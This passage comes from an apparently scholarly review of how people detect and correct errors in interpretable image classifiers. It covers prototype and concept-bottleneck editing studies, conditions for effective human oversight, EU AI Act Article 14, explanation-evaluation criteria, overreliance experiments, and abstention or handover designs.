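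Removing the prototypes of squares also did not make the network better at recognising birds. The photographs used to measure accuracy had no squares, so these prototypes probably contributed little to those predictions. A more relevant test would be to add a square to a photograph and see whether the prediction changes. Donnelly and colleagues instead took the edits of one participant, who had found all 27 clear cases, and counted the shortcut prototypes that remained. There were seven with Proto-RSet, all of which the participant had missed, and 21 with ProtoPDebug.

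In a second case, the researchers themselves edited a network that classifies skin lesions. They judged that ten of its 21 prototypes were duplicates or lay outside the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. According to Proto-RSet, the tenth could not be removed, and when they removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They then added 25 random training patches as new prototypes, nine of which showed mostly background. With these additions, they could remove the ten prototypes they had first rejected and the nine background ones and still match the original accuracy.

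The refusal was useful here, but it exposes a weakness in the guarantee. Proto-RSet guarantees a low loss on the training images, where the shortcut works. The more a shortcut lowers that loss, the more likely the software is to report that the shortcut is indispensable. Donnelly and colleagues allowed for this in the experiment with squares by accepting a loss 20% rather than 10% above the lowest.

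### Pruning a concept

Yuksekgonul and colleagues edit post-hoc concept bottleneck models, in which a single layer of weights turns concept scores into classes. Pruning a concept means setting its weight for one class to zero. Pruning alone does little for the images whose predictions need correcting. Suppose the class "keyboard" has weights of 2 for "keys", 1 for "desk" and 3 for "cat", and a photograph without a cat scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0 on these concepts. Its keyboard score is 2.6 both before and after "cat" is pruned, because a concept that scores 0 adds nothing to the total.

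They therefore also rescale the remaining weights so that their total stays the same:

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{pruned}} |w_j|}{\sum_{j\ \text{kept}} |w_j|}\right).$$

The weights for keys and desk double, and the score rises to 5.2. In ten tests where the researchers knew the shortcut and pruned it themselves, accuracy on the affected class rose from 65.6% to 68.6% with pruning alone and to 75.0% with rescaling.

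They then asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to do the pruning in nine tasks. For each task, participants saw the five classes, the class of interest and the ten concepts with the largest weights for it. Participants had instructions to remove concepts that might stop the model from working well in the real world, such as ones that seemed unrelated to the class. Nobody told them what the shortcut was, and they saw no accuracy figures until the end. The table gives average accuracy on new images of the affected class that lack the shortcut.

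| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random concepts pruned | 60.4% |
| Concepts pruned by participants | 71.9% |
| Best concepts pruned, chosen with test images | 74.0% |
| Model trained further on images without the shortcut | 82.4% |

Participants removed 3.65 concepts per task in about 34 seconds, and each participant's edits improved the models on average. This is the best evidence that people can repair an image classifier through its explanations, because participants had to work out for themselves which concepts did not belong. They still had a good deal of help, since they knew which class to examine, had only ten concepts to consider, and needed only common sense to see that a cat is not part of a keyboard. Ten radiological signs would be harder to judge.

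The benefit varied. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.7%, and overall accuracy across the five classes rose by 5.4 points. With equal numbers of test images per class, the gain on keyboards accounts for almost all of that rise, so accuracy on the other four classes did not fall on average. For televisions that had always appeared with a fireplace in training, accuracy rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%.

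The shortcut can survive pruning in a hybrid model, which adds a second set of weights applied directly to the latent vector. These weights may still respond to cats after the user has pruned "cat". When the researchers pruned known shortcuts, the hybrid gained 5.8 points and the plain model 9.3, but in the study with participants their gains were almost equal (9.4 and 9.9 points). A plain model can also keep part of a shortcut if a related concept such as "whiskers" still has weight.

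### Reusing earlier corrections

When users correct the model on single images, their corrections also show where it goes wrong. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) store these corrections in a memory with the latent vector of each corrected image. If a new image's vector lies within a set distance of a stored one, the software applies the same correction. Otherwise the model predicts as usual.

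No people took part in the experiments. Software found the mistakes by comparing predictions with the true labels and used the true concept values as corrections. The table compares the memory with further training of the network on the same corrected images.

| Task | No reuse | Memory | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs with altered lighting, blur or noise | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
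| Odd or even digits, few nines in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Odd or even digits, colour as a shortcut | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The bird result is weaker than it looks because the new images were altered copies of the ones the software had already corrected. A stored correction for one sparrow may help little with a different sparrow in a different pose.

The third task shows the limits of using a memory to repair a model. The network still relied on colour, and the memory overrode its result only for images close to a known mistake. Further training changed the network itself and did much better. However, users can inspect a memory and delete a correction that turns out to be wrong. This is useful because Steinmann and colleagues assume that all feedback is correct, and a wrong correction would spread to every similar image.

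The memory can also flag predictions to check by finding images that resemble earlier mistakes. On ordinary bird photographs, it was hardly better than the model's own class probabilities, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.84. When each training photograph carried a coloured patch that was absent from the test photographs, the memory's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the probabilities. A network that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong, so its probabilities are a poor warning. But both methods had some labelled images without the shortcut to learn from, and a developer who has no reason to suspect a shortcut may not have collected any.

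### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In most of these experiments, somebody already knew what was wrong with the model, but Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when nobody does. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned a random half of the participants about possible shortcuts. Participants saw heatmaps, TCAV concept scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or no explanation.

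Of the explanations, only the concept scores helped, and only when people had been warned and the shortcut was visible. TCAV is at a disadvantage when the shortcut is unknown, because someone has to think of a concept, such as a hospital tag, before they can collect examples of it.

A second analysis, using software instead of people, suggests why heatmaps fail too. Adebayo and colleagues trained some networks to rely on a shortcut (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) and others not to. They then compared the two groups' explanations for ordinary images without the shortcut. The explanations did not differ enough to reveal the faulty networks reliably. Heatmaps could also raise false alarms by highlighting a tag that the network did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some post-hoc explanations. It also compares explanations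 from networks with and without a shortcut, but a person might not notice a difference that software can measure.

In prototype and bottleneck models, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test, the prototypes and weights describe what the network learned from the training images. This is a clear advantage, because a reviewer can come across a shortcut without a test image that contains it. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) reports that unwanted text in x-rays was easy to identify among the prototypes of a fracture classifier, and that people could correct the model by switching such prototypes off. However, the researchers who spot these faults know a great deal about how networks fail. The lay participants who judged backgrounds and coloured squares knew what to look for, and those who pruned concepts knew which class to examine.

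Some shortcuts would escape even a careful reviewer. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, a blurred background was harder to detect than a tag. Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks on compressed photographs, and a reviewer would have found nothing to remove among the prototypes of those networks.

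## What human oversight needs beyond an explanation

A radiologist may see that a classifier graded a knee on the wrong evidence, but this helps the patient only if the radiologist can still change the grade and takes the trouble to do so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

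- **Causal power:** they can change the system or its effects in a way that matters.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can choose among the available actions and carry out their choice, which requires staying attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, and weigh it sensibly against other interests.

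An explanation mainly helps with epistemic access. In their table linking system features to the four conditions, Sterz and colleagues list understandability as supporting only this one. The help is partial, because a person can know what a model relied on without knowing that its prediction is wrong.

A concept model with editable values also gives its overseer some causal power. But Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference. The sliders in Furby and colleagues' skin study gave clinicians real but weak control, because few adjustments changed the model's diagnosis and clinicians could overrule the model without them.

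Explanations may also harm oversight. The same table lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, as a threat to every condition except causal power. An explanation that makes a model more persuasive could therefore weaken the other three conditions while improving knowledge of the model. The table is the researchers' judgement, and they say parts of it need empirical study.

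An overseer's self-control and intentions depend mostly on the job. Attention drifts when a system rarely fails, and someone who has to write a report after every override may let a doubtful prediction stand. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while these are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that providers must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues match these to their own conditions roughly as follows.

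| Overseers must be able to | Condition |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Causal power, self-control |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Causal power, self-control |

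These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by EU product law, which include many medical devices.

The regulation also leaves gaps. A system on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An arthritis classifier sold to private clinics in 2027 and never redesigned might never have to meet Article 14. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and it may limit the oversight requirements there.

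Article 14 mentions explanations only in passing. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The article does not require a system to explain each prediction, set a standard of faithfulness, or require proof that overseers catch errors. A black box might therefore comply if it had good documentation and an override button. A prototype network might not comply if its users could not oversee it effectively.

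Technical standards and courts will have to settle what "effectively" means. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list includes understanding the output but does not mention the input. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law's focus on providers, because automation bias also arises from a system's design and the context in which people use it.

### How researchers score explanations

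Without a legal standard, developers can choose from many technical scores. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) groups these scores under twelve properties whose names begin with "co".

| Property | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the explanation match the computation? | Delete the highlighted pixels and measure the similarity again |
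| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Ask people to predict the model's output |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Retrain from a different random start |
| Continuity | Do similar images get similar explanations? | Add slight noise or compression |
| Contrastivity | Does it separate one class from another? | Compare the prototypes of different classes |
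| Covariate complexity | How complex are its features? | Measure the purity of prototypes |
| Compactness | How long is it? | Count the prototypes |
| Composition | How is it laid out? | Compare formats with the same content |
| Confidence | Does it include accurate probabilities? | Compare stated confidence with accuracy |
| Context | Is it relevant to the user? | Run studies in laboratories and workplaces |
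| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know? | Compare it with expert labels |
| Controllability | Can the user change it? | Let people remove prototypes |

Nauta and Seifert consider prototype models correct by design, except for the pictures of the prototypes, and complete by design. This is true of the full calculation but not of the few matches that a user sees.

Researchers have seldom checked whether people oversee a model better when its explanations score higher. The HIVE experiments allow a crude comparison of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's prototypes were purer, and workers were better at telling its correct predictions from its incorrect ones, but ProtoTree's explanations were more compact. The two models differ in too many respects for this comparison to establish which property mattered.

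There is better evidence on the length of concept lists. When Ramaswamy and colleagues lengthened the list from 8 to 32 concepts, workers recognised fewer of the concepts but identified the model's prediction about as often. On confidence, the 2024 melanoma study found that clinicians trusted the model equally whether or not the display showed strong evidence. The most encouraging result concerns controllability. People who pruned concepts in the study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved the models.

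Consistency and continuity scores compare explanations with one another and don't involve users. The 2026 review of clinical studies found that even studies with users seldom measure how well those users detect errors.

### A transparent model that people corrected less

Researchers usually test completeness with users by asking them to predict a model's output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that people can get better at this without making better use of the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula.

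The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some workers saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. Every group saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference between groups came from the presentation. The explanation was completely faithful because it showed the coefficients that made up the model.

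In the first experiment, workers who saw the two-feature formula were clearly best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than workers who saw an eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The workers then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, which was far too high. Workers who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than workers who could not (p = 0.003), and a second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

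Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, they tested this by warning some workers that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among workers who got no warning, those who saw the coefficients did worse, as before. Workers who got the warning corrected the model more, whether or not they saw the coefficients, and the difference between clear and black-box models was no longer significant.

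This result is a serious problem for the view that a faithful, readable explanation is enough for error detection, although the study used house prices rather than images and the workers were not experts. It is less of a problem for using transparent models in development. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the coefficients that the model would overprice it. A developer could search the weights of a concept bottleneck model for likely failures in the same way.

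### When checking costs less than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that explanations often fail to help because people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, it gives them no new reason to check.

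The experiments used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first study also saw a highlighted path to that exit. The path passed through a wall whenever the AI's answer was wrong. Seeing the path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid that was hard to solve by eye.

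In later studies, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted path instead of a written list of turns. It also fell when a correct answer earned more money.

The maze was an unusually good case for explanations, because a path without a wall in it proves that the exit is right. Ten convincing matches to a clay-coloured sparrow don't prove that the bird is one. A simple inequality includes this difference. Let $e$ be the model's error rate, and let $w$ and $r$ be the shares of wrong and right predictions that a person rejects after checking. If $L$ is the harm from an accepted error, $F$ the cost of rejecting a right answer and $c$ the effort of checking, then checking is better than accepting everything when

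$$c < e\,w\,L - (1-e)\,r\,F.$$

This assumes that someone else, such as an expert, resolves the rejected cases correctly. For a maze, $w$ can be close to 1 and $r$ close to 0. With the rates that HIVE measured for ProtoPNet and a model that is 90% accurate, the right side is about $0.046L - 0.241F$. Even if checking took no effort, an accepted error would have to do more than five times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer for checking to be worthwhile. That may well be true in medicine, but it isn't for identifying birds.

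### The cost of ten matches or thirty concepts

In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, each extra concept added about 1.2 seconds to the time workers needed. On that trend, thirty concepts take about 44 seconds, and the full list in the standard bird models would take more than two minutes.

The closest figure for the time needed to check prototype matches comes from the ProtoPDebug study, where people took about six seconds per patch, or about a minute for ten. They only had to tell bird from background. Judging whether two patches are similar in the relevant way is harder, so checking ten matches probably takes longer.

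An expert who recognises a species or a benign mole within a few seconds has little reason to spend a minute studying an explanation. A beginner might need far longer than that to identify a sparrow unaided, so the explanation would save them time, but they don't know which differences between two wings matter. Explanations therefore often save the most effort for the people least able to check them.

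Making an explanation easy to check isn't enough either. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' sparrow task had only six concepts to check, but they still left most of the wrong ones unchanged.

These explanations probably help most when finding the answer takes a slow search but checking it is easy once someone points to it. The maze account fits the chest x-ray experiment well, where explanations reduced false alarms but did not help radiologists find more disease. A radiologist can quickly see that a marked spot contains no lesion, but a lesion the model missed has no mark, so finding it still requires a full search.

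### Judging first

Asking people for their own answer before they see the model's is one way to make them look at the case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their third experiment, and seeing the model's coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting its errors on unusual apartments. The researchers had also shortened the training and dropped the step in which workers guessed the model's prediction, so judging first may not be the only reason for the change.

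In an earlier experiment described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, measures such as making people wait for an explanation reduced their reliance on wrong predictions, but also on right ones. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

Judging first also doesn't save any work, so it suits a doctor who has to read every image anyway. The first judgement may not stay independent for long. In a pilot for the apartment study, people who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments made first guesses closer to its predictions, even before seeing those predictions.

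The person then has two opinions to combine. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model what can go wrong. Let $\ell_H$ and $\ell_A$ be the strength of the person's evidence and the AI's, with the sign showing which of two answers each favours. Someone who treats the two as independent decides by the sign of

$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A,$$

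where $\beta$ is their trust in the AI. If both noticed the same irregular border on a mole, this sum counts the border twice. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When $\lambda > 1 - \beta/2$, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. With full trust ($\beta = 1$), this can happen once the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence.

Concept models are open to this problem because they use the same features as experts, but their list of concepts shows the doctor where the evidence overlaps, which a diagnosis alone does not. Kong and colleagues did not test explanations or images. In the data they used, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help and gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so too little trust was the larger problem. Their model implies that an organisation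 should not show people advice from an AI that is too weak, and should let a strong enough one decide alone.

### Contrasting the leading answers

Showing evidence for the model's second choice lets the user compare it with the evidence for the first. It can also shorten the explanation, because concepts that count equally for both classes can be left out. In the three-concept sparrow example, the user would have only the wing and the chest to check.

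The evidence for contrast is mixed. In the PCNN study, showing people a photograph from each of the five most probable species helped them judge bird predictions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on difficult written questions. When the language model GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

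People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions that the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not significant. Contrast therefore mainly helped people adopt right answers, though the test had only 122 questions and may have missed a modest benefit for error detection.

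### Models that abstain

If a model withholds its uncertain predictions, people do not have to look for them. Gaube and colleagues call this form of oversight "handover" and consider it less demanding than error detection. Handover works only if the model is uncertain in the cases it would get wrong, and if people do better than the model on the cases it passes to them.

Xu and colleagues used confidence scores to choose between the model's answer and a person's answer for each question. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor indicator of which questions those were.

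Image classifiers may have better warning signs. PIP-Net, for example, can abstain when no prototype matches. Sterz and colleagues describe another method, conformal prediction, in which the model outputs a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one class, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. The chosen probability holds on average over images like those used to calibrate the method, so it may not hold for images from a new scanner.

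A concept model can also refer only its low-confidence concepts to a doctor, instead of the whole case. Xu and colleagues tested a similar approach by having GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and refer those on which its confidence was below 0.8. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions that divided naturally into independent parts. It did not improve judgements of whether someone was being deceptive, perhaps because the answer depended on the whole conversation. An arthritis grade based on separate signs in the joint is easier to divide this way than a diagnosis based on the overall look of a lesion.

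Abstention does not catch confident mistakes, such as those a network makes when it relies on a hospital's tag. To find them, someone has to review predictions on which the model did not abstain and which its user did not question. In Gaube and colleagues' example of a system that detects bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist does this by auditing diagnoses, while clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the model's performance.
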